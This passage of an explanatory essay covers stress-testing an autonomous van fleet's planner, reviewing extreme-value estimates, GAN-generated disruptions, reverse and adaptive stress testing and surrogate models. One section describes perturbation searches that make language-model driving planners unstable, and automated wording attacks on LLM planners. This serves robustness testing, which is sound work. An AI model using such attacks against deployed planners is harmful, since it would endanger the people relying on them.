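The highest and lowest estimates are about an hour apart at the edge of the record and nearly three hours apart ten times beyond it. The data can't be used to tell which row is right, because an estimate of γ from 50 values has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way. As Engelke and colleagues put it, there is no information in regions without data, so any guarantee about them needs an added assumption. They add that flexible learned models are built on very few assumptions, which helps within the range of the data but leads to arbitrary behaviour outside it. Machine-learning weather models, for example, perform worse than physical models on record-breaking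 weather. A tester should therefore be wary of using a learned traffic simulator to model a stretched event.

*Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, a study of a simulated atmosphere, cautions that *n* yearly extremes do not safely support estimates for periods longer than *n* years. Under that rule, a company with a three-year-old fleet could estimate almost nothing about rare events from its own records. Dam engineers must estimate further beyond their records. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019), a manual for American dam safety, a site often has 50 to 100 years of records, but a high-hazard dam needs estimates for floods with a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000. Engineers fill part of the gap with historical accounts, geological traces of ancient floods, and records from other sites in the region. The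 van company could similarly use the bridge authority's closure logs, which may go back decades, and records of closures in other river cities.

The manual warns engineers not to fit one curve to floods with different causes, such as ordinary storms and tropical ones. The company should likewise separate closures for roadworks from closures for floods. The manual also warns that scaling up a single past flood does not represent the full risk, because a flood with the same volume can load a dam very differently if it arrives in another pattern. Similarly, a six-hour closure that begins without warning at 4 pm tests the fleet differently from one that the city announced for midnight.

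An estimate from a fitted curve can even be lower than the highest value on record. *Extreme value theory applied to the millennial sunspot number series* (2018) estimated the level that solar activity reaches once in 10,000 years. For a series based on carbon-14, the estimates ran from 73.9 to 74.5, although the series already contained a value of 78.8. That peak lay within the margin of error, so the method had not strictly failed, but a stress test based on the central estimate would have been milder than the recorded peak.

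A tester often doesn't need to estimate a probability. The company can test closures of a crossing lasting 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours and note when losses first exceed a limit. If that happens at seven hours and the longest closure on record is six, the margin is small whichever probability curve is right.

### Combining known events

Suppose each of the four crossings is shut on 1 per cent of days. If the closures are independent, all four will be shut on the same day about once in 270,000 years (0.01 to the fourth power, or one day in 100 million). A company could reasonably ignore that risk. But if a regional event, such as a flood or a security alert, shuts all four on one day in 1,000, they will close together about once every three years, which is 100,000 times as often.

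The difference would not appear in any single crossing's closure log, since each crossing can still be shut on exactly 1 per cent of days. It may not appear in the joint record either, because even at the higher rate there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 days of a fleet's records include no day when all four crossings were shut.

A more sensitive check is how often a particular second crossing is shut on days when the first is shut. Independent closures would give 1 per cent, and the regional event raises this to about 11 per cent. Engelke and colleagues describe a similar measure for extremes in general, the chance that one quantity is extreme given that another is, as the threshold for "extreme" rises. If the measure stays above zero, the extremes keep coinciding however severe they become. But each crossing is shut on only about ten days in 1,000, so 11 per cent represents a single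 day, which is weak evidence.

The crossings' shared dependencies are better evidence. Two bridges might depend on the same flood gauge or electricity substation. The police might close all four crossings with one order. The vans might get all their closure data from one map supplier, so a single error could make the planner treat all four as closed. Each shared dependency is a reason to test the joint closure even if it has never appeared in the record.

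Four crossings, each open or shut, give 16 patterns. With four times of day and three staffing levels, that makes 192 runs, few enough for a simulator. A longer list of events produces far too many combinations, so testers have to begin with events that share a cause.

Testers can underestimate the disruption from combined events if they just add the events' separate effects. A flood that shuts two of a city's four crossings also pushes the rest of the city's traffic onto the two that stay open, and a van that normally crosses in five minutes may take fifty. The simulation has to include that other traffic to capture the worst delays.

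### Removing a function, whatever the cause

Planners cannot list every possible threat. Smith, Gaiewski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* that tests built on chosen threats suffer from "tunnel vision" because they reveal only weaknesses to those threats. They favour a "threat agnostic" approach, which examines how a system performs when it loses a part, whatever the cause.

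This makes testing efficient. If the company makes all 12 remote staff unavailable for two hours, a single run covers a fire alarm, a telephone failure, a cyberattack and a bad outbreak of flu. At NATS, switching off both flight-plan systems in an exercise would have shown how slowly staff could enter plans by hand, even if nobody had thought of duplicate waypoint codes.

The company needs a list of everything the service relies on before it can decide what to remove. The Prudential Regulation Authority asks firms to map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each important service, including anything a supplier provides. Testers can then make a scenario harder by removing more resources or keeping one unavailable for longer.

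The fleet can respond very differently to losing electricity, map updates or the mobile network. Without electricity, traffic lights and the depot's chargers stop working at once, but the vans drive on for hours, and some may then run out of charge with nowhere to recharge. Losing map updates does little harm until a road closes, because yesterday's map is still mostly right, so the test has to include a road closure. Without the mobile network, vans can't ask for help and the company can't recall them, so their onboard software must already determine what they do next. A test that removed each function for only ten minutes would reveal very little of the harm from losing electricity or map updates.

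The cause still matters because it determines how much warning the company gets, how long the loss lasts and what else fails with it. A long power cut can also disable mobile masts once their batteries run down, so testers should remove power and mobile service together as well as separately. Removing a function also doesn't test what happens when it keeps working but supplies false information. The regulator therefore asks banks to test the integrity of their resources as well as their availability. In 2022, Southwest's scheduling system was still running but no longer had accurate crew locations.

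The banking regulator accepts that some firms can't stay within their tolerances if essential infrastructure such as power, transport or telecommunications is unavailable. This allowance fits a fleet poorly because a bank without power mainly fails its own customers, while 300 vans without a network can obstruct ambulances that other people need. The company might reasonably accept late medicines when every crossing is shut, but it has no comparable excuse for breaking the ambulance limit, because it chose to put the vans on the road.

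### Sampling from a generative model

A generative model learns the patterns in a set of examples and produces similar new ones. *Data-Driven Stress Testing of Intermodal Freight Networks Using GAN-Generated Disruption Scenarios* (Wang, Camur and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to freight that moves by road, rail and river through the Tennessee Valley in the southeastern United States. It uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into synthetic events, and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training pushes the generator towards events that the discriminator can't tell from real ones.

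The researchers trained a separate GAN for each of five states on county records of severe weather. Each scenario specifies places and a time period. The researchers delete every transport link that passes through those places during that period, and an optimiser then finds the cheapest way to move ten shipments over two weeks. The cost includes transport, lateness penalties and a charge for carbon emissions. Without disruption, the cost is $4.92 million.

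| Scenario | Origin | Change in total cost | Lateness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | – | – | $2,158 |
| Mississippi flood, 2023 | Historical | +3.5% | $19,667 |
| Tornado outbreak, 2024 | Historical | +0.5% | $13,294 |
| Mississippi low water, 2023 | Historical | 0 | $2,158 |
| Tennessee River flood | Generated | +27% | $4,065 |
| Lower Mississippi storm | Generated | +0.3% | $4,065 |
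| Ohio River disruption | Generated | 0 | $2,158 |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a rise of about 3 per cent under historical disruptions and over 25 per cent under generated ones, and conclude that correlated failures at several places drive the risk. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because it uses the worst of three historical events and the worst of three generated ones, and the researchers aimed the generated ones at critical river corridors and well-connected hubs. Two of the historical events were on the Mississippi, where this freight has alternatives. A fairer comparison would run every storm in the database through the same optimiser.

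The study's results also suggest a simpler explanation. In a separate experiment that used no generative model, the researchers closed eight river ports one at a time. Closing the Port of Knoxville raised the total cost by 21 per cent. One of their regional scenarios, a disruption of North Alabama, has the same cost to the dollar as closing Knoxville, so any other closures in it apparently added nothing. The single-port experiment showed that this freight depends heavily on Knoxville, which is the study's most useful finding.

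The ranking also depends on the measure. The generated Tennessee River flood has by far the highest total cost of the six, but the real Mississippi flood has the highest lateness penalty, almost five times that of the Tennessee flood. A company that set its loss limit on late deliveries would have learned more from the historical record.

A better GAN is unlikely to have gone further beyond the past, because of how Wang and colleagues chose theirs. They tried 81 configurations and kept the one with the highest average of three scores, which measure how closely the synthetic data match the real data, what share of real events the synthetic ones cover, and what share of synthetic events fall within the range of the real ones. All three scores are higher when the synthetic data stay close to the record, so a flood unlike any in the database would count as an error and lower the third. The researchers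 also report that the chosen GAN smooths isolated extremes and acknowledge that it may underrepresent very rare events.

Training one GAN per state was a sensible compromise, because a single network for the whole region produced vague scenarios and networks for individual counties overfitted. Another drawback, however, is that five networks trained separately cannot learn that a storm in Tennessee tends to reach Alabama the same day. These are the correlations that matter most when several crossings or ports can fail together.

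The model treats each disruption crudely, overstating some effects and understating others. It closes every affected link completely, which exaggerates a partial problem such as low water that forces barges to carry less. But it also leaves out changing congestion, and the optimiser's input includes which links will be shut and for how long. A real dispatcher would send some loads towards a closed port before hearing about the closure. It is hard to say which error is larger.

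The study's estimate of an expected cost of $5.11 million a year needs correcting before anyone uses it. The figure is a weighted average of the cost with no disruption and the costs of disruptions in six regions. Each of those costs covers ten shipments over two weeks, so the average also covers two weeks rather than a year. The published weights add up to 92 per cent, and the average is $5.11 million only if the missing 8 per cent is assigned the cost with no disruption. The weights are based on how often the GAN produced each kind of event, which is not the same as the chance of that event in a given two weeks. The estimated extra cost of about $190,000 has the same problems.

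Dai and colleagues expect generative models to smooth away rare cases, because training rewards them for producing typical ones. They propose a generator that searches within a set distance of the data for the scenarios most damaging to a particular plan. That is a better target for stress testing, but the test then depends heavily on the distance chosen. They suggest calibrating the distance on past periods of stress, which ties the test to the record again.

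A GAN is more useful for producing ordinary bad days. The van company could generate thousands of storm days with realistic rain, traffic and orders, then add to each one a closure or network failure created by another method.

### Asking experts and language models

People can describe a disruption mechanism that appears in no data. A bridge engineer may know that a lifting bridge can jam half open in extreme heat. A firefighter may point out that crews lay hoses across the road, and that a van programmed not to drive over hoses will be stuck until the fire is out. Smith and colleagues note that supply-chain stress tests began as workshops that drew on this kind of knowledge, which made managers more aware of how their networks depended on each other but could not estimate how losses would develop over time. A simulation can fill this gap by estimating the consequences of the mechanisms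 that experts describe.

People in expert groups remember the last crisis best and tend to follow whoever speaks first. The company can reduce both problems by asking people separately before they meet, and by including some from outside the business, such as tow-truck drivers and hospital porters. It can also collect incidents and near misses from other sectors and countries as well as its own, as the Prudential Regulation Authority suggests firms do.

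A language model can supply hundreds of ideas in minutes and draws on far more reading than any workshop, but the ideas may be the wrong ones. Dai and colleagues describe such a model as producing the most plausible continuation of its prompt, and the most plausible disaster is likely to be a famous one. This is inferred from how the models work, and measuring the scenarios they produce could overturn it. Prompts that start from a function and a loss limit probably help. For example, "List ways in which the vans could treat an open bridge as shut" is less likely to produce another earthquake than "list possible disasters".

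Testers should group the suggested disruptions by mechanism before counting them, whoever proposed them. If 200 suggestions describe only eight ways of losing a crossing and three of losing the network, the company has 11 mechanisms to test. Testers also need to describe each in enough detail to run a test. For the faulty map update, they must specify when the error arrives, which vans receive it, whether the vans' cameras can show that the map is wrong, and how long the supplier takes to correct it.

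### How a weak scenario set shows itself

The clearest sign of a weak set of scenarios is that the fleet passes all of them. The fleet may be excellent, but the testers have not found out where it breaks, and they should increase the severity until something does. Another sign is that the worst scenario is milder than the worst day on record, as could have happened with the sunspot estimates.

Scenarios that don't change the results are worth re-examining. In the Tennessee Valley study, two of the six main scenarios and three of the eight port closures left the cost unchanged. Wang and colleagues interpret this as spare capacity for the shipments they modelled, and add that these ports may still matter for other freight. The study modelled only ten shipments, so a closure could easily affect none of them. If a quarter of the fleet's scenarios change no measurement, the company's network may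 be robust, or the company may have simulated too few deliveries to detect any effect.

Testers should also check how many scenarios involve more than one failure with a shared cause. Even 500 single-failure scenarios could not have revealed the trouble with the four crossings. Running many scenarios also doesn't help if they all break the same limit in the same way. When one port accounts for most of the damage, testers should rerun every scenario with that port shut to see what breaks next.

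In the most demanding check, the company removes its worst day from the records, gives the rest to people who do not know about that day, and asks them to build a scenario set. It then compares the day with the set, one loss limit at a time. Willing builders who haven't heard of the event can be hard to find, so an incident from another city's fleet may work better. If the set contains nothing as bad, the gap shows what to change. If the real closure lasted longer than any in the set, the builders need to stretch closures further. If something failed that they never thought to remove, their list of functions was incomplete.

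## Working backwards from failure to its causes

Even a small network has too many possible disruptions to list. Suppose that in each minute of an hour, one of three things happens to the van fleet: nothing, a surge of traffic, or the closure of a crossing. That allows 3⁶⁰ different sequences, a 29-digit number, without counting weather, staffing or mechanisms nobody has thought of.

Reverse stress testing and adaptive stress testing both start from a failure and look for its likely causes. In a reverse stress test, testers choose a size of loss and calculate which disruptions would most probably produce it. The method comes from finance, where regulators require banks to use it. Its simplest form needs a formula that links disruptions to losses. In adaptive stress testing, a program searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. This search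 needs no such formula, so it suits a planner that reacts to each disturbance.

### The likeliest way to lose a given amount

On a given day, two of the van company's crossings lose *x*₁ and *x*₂ units of capacity compared with their averages, where a negative loss is a gain. We assume that the losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each crossing's loss (its standard deviation squared) and the covariance of the two losses (their correlation times both standard deviations). The weighted total is *w*ᵀ*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where each weight is the amount that one unit lost at that crossing adds to the total.

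The probability density of a pattern of losses *x* is proportional to exp(−½ *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x*). The likeliest pattern with a total of *L* is therefore the one that makes *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x* as small as possible while *w*ᵀ*x* = *L*. The standard method for minimising under a constraint takes three steps:

1. At the minimum, Σ⁻¹*x* is a multiple of *w*, so *x* = λΣ*w* for some number λ.
2. The constraint then becomes λ*w*ᵀΣ*w* = *L*, so λ = *L*/(*w*ᵀΣ*w*).
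3. The likeliest pattern is *x* = *L*Σ*w*/(*w*ᵀΣ*w*).

With equal weights, a crossing accounts for a large share of the loss if its capacity varies a lot or if it tends to fail with the others. Suppose the capacities of two crossings have standard deviations of 10 and 20 units, both weights are 1, and the fleet breaches its loss limit when the total loss reaches 60 units.

| | No correlation | Correlation 0.5 |
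|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0 | 100 |
| Σ*w* | (100, 400) | (200, 500) |
| Variance of the total | 500 | 700 |
| Likeliest split of 60 units | 12 and 48 | 17 and 43 |
| Loss in standard deviations of the total | 2.68 | 2.27 |
| Chance of losing 60 or more | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The correlation changes the split only a little but triples the probability, from about one day in 270 to one in 86.

Other splits are also worth testing. With no correlation and a total loss of exactly 60 units, the most likely loss at the first crossing is 12, with a standard deviation of about 9, so anything from 3 to 21 would be unremarkable. Testers can run several splits in that range. The formula gives only the size of each loss, not its cause, so they can then ask the bridge authority what could take 12 units from the first crossing and 48 from the second on the same day.

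This split depends on the assumption that losses follow a bell curve. If two crossings are identical, the formula divides a loss of 60 into 30 and 30. But if the losses are independent and have heavy tails, for example Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 10, the most likely split is about 55 and 5, because one huge loss is more probable than two large ones. Testers who wrongly assumed a bell curve would simulate two half-blocked bridges instead of the near-total loss of one.

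### Tracing a shortage of copper wire

Smith and colleagues describe their study of American copper wire imports as the first use of reverse stress testing on a supply chain. They used United Nations trade records from January 2018 to December 2024 to build a network of four tiers: ore, unrefined copper, refined copper and wire. They treated each country's trade in each good as a separate supplier. The cleaned data contained 141,204 transactions between 125 countries. The researchers specified losses of 5, 20 and 50 per cent of a year's wire imports and worked back from each to its possible causes.

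Their estimator starts with the formula above, with equal weights for all wire suppliers. Each supplier's loss then becomes the target for a new calculation among its own suppliers, and so on back to the ore. An adjustment keeps shipments from becoming negative. To estimate Σ, the researchers total each supplier's shipments for each of five successive periods, calculate the four percentage changes between them, and cap each change at 100 per cent in either direction.

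With four changes and 20 suppliers, the researchers would have only 80 numbers from which to estimate the 210 distinct entries of Σ. The five periods would also average about 17 months each over the seven years, so a two-month strike might hardly show.

The table gives the largest losses from this calculation, in thousands of tonnes.

| Loss of wire imports | Largest wire losses | Largest ore losses |
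|---|---|---|
| 5% | Canada 4.39, Mexico 0.73 | Turkey, Spain and Brazil 0.04 each |
| 20% | Canada 26.45, Mexico 3.45 | Brazil 0.12, Turkey 0.10 |
| 50% | Canada 84.57, Mexico 8.87 | Brazil 0.18, Turkey 0.14 |

The ore losses are tiny partly because the model often stops tracing losses before it reaches the mines. If a country ships more of a good than its recorded imports can explain, the model treats the excess as coming from reserves, which have no suppliers. Canada's wire industry has no recorded imports of copper from the earlier tiers, so the model cannot trace the largest loss in the table back to a refinery or a mine. Smith and colleagues suggest that the records may be incomplete or that Canada makes the refined copper itself.

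In the middle tiers, Chile and Bulgaria have the largest losses of unrefined copper, while the United States has the largest losses of refined copper at all three loss levels. American wire imports apparently depend in part on copper that the United States first exports. A buyer who looked only at direct suppliers would miss this dependence.

The researchers then repeated the calculation with 1,000 randomly altered versions of each covariance matrix, drawn from the inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard source of random covariance matrices. The results differed sharply. For a 5 per cent loss, the five main sources of lost ore changed from Turkey, Spain, Brazil, the United States and Georgia to Canada, the United States, Australia, Taiwan and Papua New Guinea.

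Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to the original calculation's sensitivity to Σ and consider the sampled results more stable. But the sampled matrices derive from the same four changes, so their stability doesn't show that the results are accurate. Both sets of results show Canada's importance to the wire tier, which is also clear from import shares alone.

The more surprising conclusion is that many small and medium suppliers failing together can cause as much trouble as the failure of one dominant supplier. Chile, the main source of ore in the network, does not have the largest predicted ore loss in any of the three scenarios. The idea is plausible, but I would not redirect a purchasing budget based on this evidence, because it comes from the tier where the two lists disagree badly.

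### When the record decides what is likely

The main objection to reverse stress testing is that it identifies the most likely failure using past data, which testers were trying not to rely on. If the two crossings have never closed together, their estimated correlation in Σ will be close to zero. A loss of 60 units will then appear to be a one-in-270 event that comes mostly from one crossing. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes past transactions contain everything relevant about how the supply chain works.

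One reply is to vary the covariance. In the two-crossing example, raising the correlation from 0 to 1 changes the split from 12 and 48 to 20 and 40, and raises the probability from 0.4 to 2.3 per cent. No correlation can raise the probability further if the standard deviations are right. But the standard deviations also come from the record. With no correlation, doubling both raises the probability from 0.4 to 9 per cent but leaves the split at 12 and 48, so the split is safer to rely on than the probability.

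This approach produces a wide range of answers, with no data to choose between them. Random variation around the estimated matrix, as in the copper study, also tends to stay close to the historical record, so testers have to add the correlations they have reason to fear, such as the one between two bridges that share a flood gauge.

Another reply is to bound the size of a disturbance instead of its probability. Testers might let each crossing lose anything up to its full capacity and look for the smallest total loss that breaks a limit. They would not need to know how often such losses have happened. However, they would need a common scale for different disturbances, and it isn't obvious how many minutes without a mobile network equal one closed bridge. They would also have to set the bound high enough not to exclude the next disaster, but low enough that the search can't shut everything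 at once, which would defeat any fleet.

Some measures of a disturbance's size also depend on the record. In an example with a car and a pedestrian, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) replaces probability with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the average, relative to the usual variation and correlations. For the most likely splits of 60 units, the distances are the 2.68 and 2.27 in the table above, so an error in Σ distorts this measure as well.

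### Searching one disturbance at a time

The formula treats all losses as simultaneous, but a fleet reacts as events unfold. If one crossing closes at 5:10 pm, the planner sends vans to another, where a surge of traffic at 5:20 does more harm than it would have earlier. Adaptive stress testing handles this by treating the search as a sequential decision problem. At each step, the search program chooses a disturbance, the simulator moves the planner and its surroundings forward in time, and the program receives a reward. Over many attempts, the program learns which choices give the highest total reward.

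Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward in three parts:

- At each step before the end, the program receives log *p*(*x* | *s*), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance *x* when the simulation is in state *s*.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed reward, *R*.
- If the run ends without failure, it loses *d*, the "miss distance", which measures how far the run was from failing.

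Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing sequence gets the highest score of any failing sequence. The miss distance helps the program improve before it has found any failure.

Suppose the van company divides an hour into six steps. In each step, nothing happens with probability 0.9, traffic surges with probability 0.09, and a crossing closes with probability 0.01. The run fails if at least 11 vans are stopped, which breaks the fleet's limit. An uneventful hour ends with two stopped vans, nine short of a failure.

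| Sequence | Sum of logs | Result | Score if *R* = 0 | Score if *R* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | −0.6 | No failure, *d* = 9 | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| One closure, two surges | −9.7 | Failure | −9.7 | 90.3 |
| Three closures | −14.1 | Failure | −14.1 | 85.9 |

With *R* at 100, the program favours one closure and two surges, which is 81 times as likely as three closures. With *R* at zero, the uneventful hour has the best score and the program learns to do nothing. Testers therefore have to make the difference in score between failing and not failing large compared with the logarithms. The version of the reward in Koren and colleagues' paper subtracts a term that the paper recommends making proportional to the log-probability. Taken literally, this would reward unlikely disturbances, so testers who copy it should check the signs.

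### Near collisions between simulated aircraft

Adaptive stress testing began with aircraft collision avoidance. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, which the simulator generated from a statistical model of radar data.

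The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not observe. They worked around this by letting the search program choose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so engineers can replay any failure exactly.

Of 100 two-aircraft encounters, 18 ended in a near collision. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between an instruction and the pilot's response. One pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and a reversal of the instruction came too late.

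The 18 per cent comes from encounters that started from positions likely to lead to a near collision, with the program choosing manoeuvres to cause one, so it does not measure how often the system would fail in ordinary use. A separate simulation ran nearly six million encounters without searching for failures. In it, another version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters, about 20 per cent fewer than the system it was due to replace.

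The other 82 encounters are harder to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the results don't show whether a near collision was impossible from the starting position or the search missed one. If the program has found the most likely failure sequence, that sequence's probability is an upper limit for every other one. But Koren and colleagues warn that the program can settle on a sequence that is only more likely than similar ones. Even a correct limit applies to each sequence separately, and many unlikely sequences can add up to a considerable risk.

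The search also covers only the disturbances testers give it. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly after a fixed delay, so no search could have found a collision caused by a pilot who ignored one.

### Dropping the likelihood term

This method also depends on past data, through *p*(*x* | *s*). If the company estimates probabilities from its records, a map error that marks every crossing as shut has a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the program will never select that error. Testers can assign such an event a nominal probability, say 1 in 1,000, but the ranking of failures then depends partly on their guess.

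Testers can also remove likelihood from the reward altogether. The search then no longer favors familiar mechanisms over new ones, but it can return many irrelevant failures. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. A search can almost always produce a crash that way, but testers learn little about the test car from it.

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies a search without a likelihood term to language models that drive a simulated car on a motorway. At each moment, the model reads a description of the traffic and chooses to merge left, merge right, accelerate, slow down or do nothing. The researchers freeze the traffic and change only the description. The search program can hide the position, speed, acceleration or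 lane data, add noise, shuffle the details, remove worked examples, and ask for a cautious or an aggressive driving style. There are 240 combinations of these settings that leave at least one kind of data visible.

The program samples five answers for each setting it visits. Its reward is the rise in "undesirability" from the previous setting. The researchers measure undesirability either by how much the five answers disagree or by how badly the chosen actions turn out. Testing all 240 settings at 20 moments takes 24,000 answers, so the researchers also ran partial searches of about 60 settings per moment. The table covers searches that used entropy to measure disagreement, and shows the share of visited settings in which the five answers included at least three different actions.

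| Model | Full search | Partial search, deep | Partial search, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 (8 billion) | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 24% | 18% | 27% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search can replace a full one. Their figures support this for describing each model, but are weak evidence that the search is good at finding unstable settings, because a random quarter of the settings would, on average, contain the same share of unstable ones as the whole. A fairer test gives guided and random searches the same budget, as they do in a later version with about 120 settings per moment.

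Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of danger. By this measure, a model that answers "accelerate" five times in front of a stationary lorry looks more reliable than one that alternates between three safe actions. Measuring the outcome of each action avoids this problem, but testers may not have a way to score actions. The reward also treats the loss of every sensor alike, so a failure that needs three sensors to go blank can rank above one that needs a little noise. The researchers note that testers could add a penalty for less likely sensor failures, which would restore part of the likelihood term.

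These models were small, and results for larger ones suggest that a search can go wrong in another way. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (February 2026) tested newer models in a navigation task that sometimes moved the agent to a different place without warning.

The 2026 study found that GPT-5.2 was almost perfect when this happened every ten steps but did worse at some intermediate frequencies. Testers of such planners therefore need to check the intermediate levels too. If they only raise the severity until something breaks, they are assuming that a system that survives a harsh disturbance will also survive a milder one.

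The choice of disturbances also depends on the type of planner. Renaming a crossing makes no difference to a classical optimiser, but *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes an automated search for changes of wording that make even strong language-model planners fail. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports that agents' performance depended more on which source of information the testers disturbed than on the kind of corruption. If testers can run only a few tests, they should therefore disturb the order book, the map and the drivers' messages before trying many kinds of corruption on one of them.

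### Predicting which tests will fail

A full simulation of 300 vans and a city's traffic might take an hour, which is too long for a search that may need thousands of runs. Testers can instead use a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts from the start of a scenario whether the system will fail, and then run the full simulation on the scenarios that look dangerous. But a surrogate trained on one system may make wrong predictions about another.

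Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, correct the surrogate during testing. They train a neural network on the failures of a stand-in system, use it to choose tests for the real system, and retrain it on the results after every 5,000 tests. They draw a fixed share of the tests, usually 20 per cent in the main experiments, at random from ordinary conditions, and the rest from scenarios where the network predicts at least a 50 per cent chance of failure.

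When tests are scarce, the researchers instead combine three surrogates and mainly adjust the weight of each. They tried both approaches on three simulated tasks. The scores below are average precision, which is 1 if the surrogate ranks every failing scenario above every passing one.

| Task | One network, before testing | One network, 10,000 tests | Three surrogates, 10,000 tests | One network, 150,000 tests |
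|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents catch a prey | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.146 | 0.156 |
| Three agents reach landmarks without colliding | 0.119 | 0.213 | 0.541 | 0.592 |
| A two-legged robot crosses rough ground | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.267 |

Correction clearly helps, although by very different amounts. The result for three surrogates makes the method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers had trained one of the three on data from the system under test. That surrogate alone scored 0.151, 0.668 and 0.214 before any correction, so the method's main achievement was to identify it. A company testing a new planner would not have such a surrogate.

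The random tests proved essential. Without them, after 150,000 tests in the prey task, 35 per cent of the scenarios the network flagged were real failures, up from 6 per cent, but the share of all failures that it flagged fell from 56 to 10 per cent. That share also fell in the walking task, from 41 to 4 per cent, though there was no such collapse in the landmark task. Where the share collapsed, the network had become very good at recognising a few kinds of failure but missed most of the others. A tester who tracked only the number of failures found per day would have thought the search was going well.

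Yang and colleagues point out that if the search includes some random tests, it will eventually reach every failure that ordinary conditions can produce. However, that can take more tests than any budget allows. The random tests also come from the ordinary distribution of scenarios, so the search will never reach a disruption outside it. The van company would have to add its invented disruptions to that distribution by hand. Results from games with three agents also don't show how well the method would work on a fleet of 300 vans.

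### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search program exploits whatever raises its score, including mistakes in the simulator. Suppose the van simulator updates road closures once a minute. The program finds that if it closes a crossing one second after an update, a van drives onto it and stays there forever, because the simulator has no rule for a vehicle on a closed road. Since a single closure is fairly likely, this failure scores higher than any realistic one, and the program keeps returning it.

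If 190 of 200 failures depend on the same condition, a closure within a second of an update, testers should inspect the update rule before blaming the planner. They should be equally suspicious when disturbances all sit at the edge of their permitted range, or when a run fails basic consistency checks, for instance if two vans occupy the same space, a parcel disappears, or a van covers 3 km in a minute.

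Replaying a failure from its random seeds does not show whether it is real or an artefact of the simulator, because the simulator repeats its own errors. Testers learn more by changing details that should not matter, such as moving the closure by a few seconds or halving the time between updates. If the failure then disappears, it may be an artefact. Lee and colleagues, for example, updated the positions of their simulated aircraft once a second. Two aircraft closing at 500 knots get about 840 feet closer in that time, which is more than the 500 feet that defined a near collision, so repeating the tests with a shorter time step would be a sensible check on their results.

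Running a different planner through the same disturbances can also help identify the cause of a failure. Lee and colleagues extended their method to search for failures that occur in a new system but not in a baseline, by running both at once and rewarding differences between them. The van company could use its simple recall rule as the baseline. If both fail in the same way, the cause may be a simulator flaw or a disruption that no planner could handle.

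Identical results can mislead in the other direction too. *Alpha* (2026) compared a language-model planner with a scripted one on robot handling tasks. Across 60 matched pairs of runs, most of them with physical faults, both planners succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the other 27. *Alpha* concludes that the language model has no reasoning deficit under such faults. But the results would also match if the faults decided every outcome regardless of what the planner did, and the test could not then have revealed a deficit.

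Before testers dismiss a failure as a flaw in the test setup, they should check whether it could happen in the real system. A flight plan that left British airspace before entering it would have looked like a bug in the test generator, but the NATS software derived one from a valid plan. Similarly, real map feeds update at intervals, so a real van could enter a crossing just after it closes. If the simulator gets only the length of the van's delay wrong, testers should correct that rule and run the search again. They should also keep a list of every failure they dismiss, with the reason.

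## Testing the planner on conditions it was not built for

When a search finds a disruption in which vans block an ambulance, the cause might be the planner, an out-of-date map or a long queue for remote help. Testing the planner alone, with prompt, correct and complete information about what has changed, narrows down the cause. If the planner still does badly, it needs more work before anyone pays for a test of the whole system.

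### How to run the test

The van company could test its planner in six steps.

1. Sort the disruptions into families, such as closed crossings, surges in orders and vans with reduced capacity. Give some whole families to someone outside the development team, who keeps them sealed until the test.
2. Freeze the planner's version, its settings and the time it has to answer. Don't retrain it on the sealed problems.
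3. Run each problem several times with different random seeds. If the planner is a learned model, also train several copies from scratch and test them all.
4. Give the same problems to a strong classical optimiser and to a simple rule.
5. Check every plan with a separate program that looks for missed customers, overloaded vans and routes over closed roads.
6. For each family, report the share of unusable plans, the average cost, the worst runs and every breach of a loss limit.

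Sealing whole families of disruptions matters because a planner trained on closures of one crossing has already learned something about closures of two. Each sealed family can test the planner on unfamiliar conditions only once, because developers will fix the weaknesses they see in the results. After that, the family can only be used to check whether old faults have returned.

The classical optimiser needs two runs, one with the same time limit as the planner to show which of the two the company should use, and one lasting several hours to provide a reference plan close to the best possible. The two methods can differ greatly in speed. On problems with delivery hours, the classical program that Yi and colleagues used took 764 seconds on average for each family of layouts, while their learned solver took 4 seconds. A plan with routes a few per cent longer may be worth having if dispatchers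 need it within seconds.

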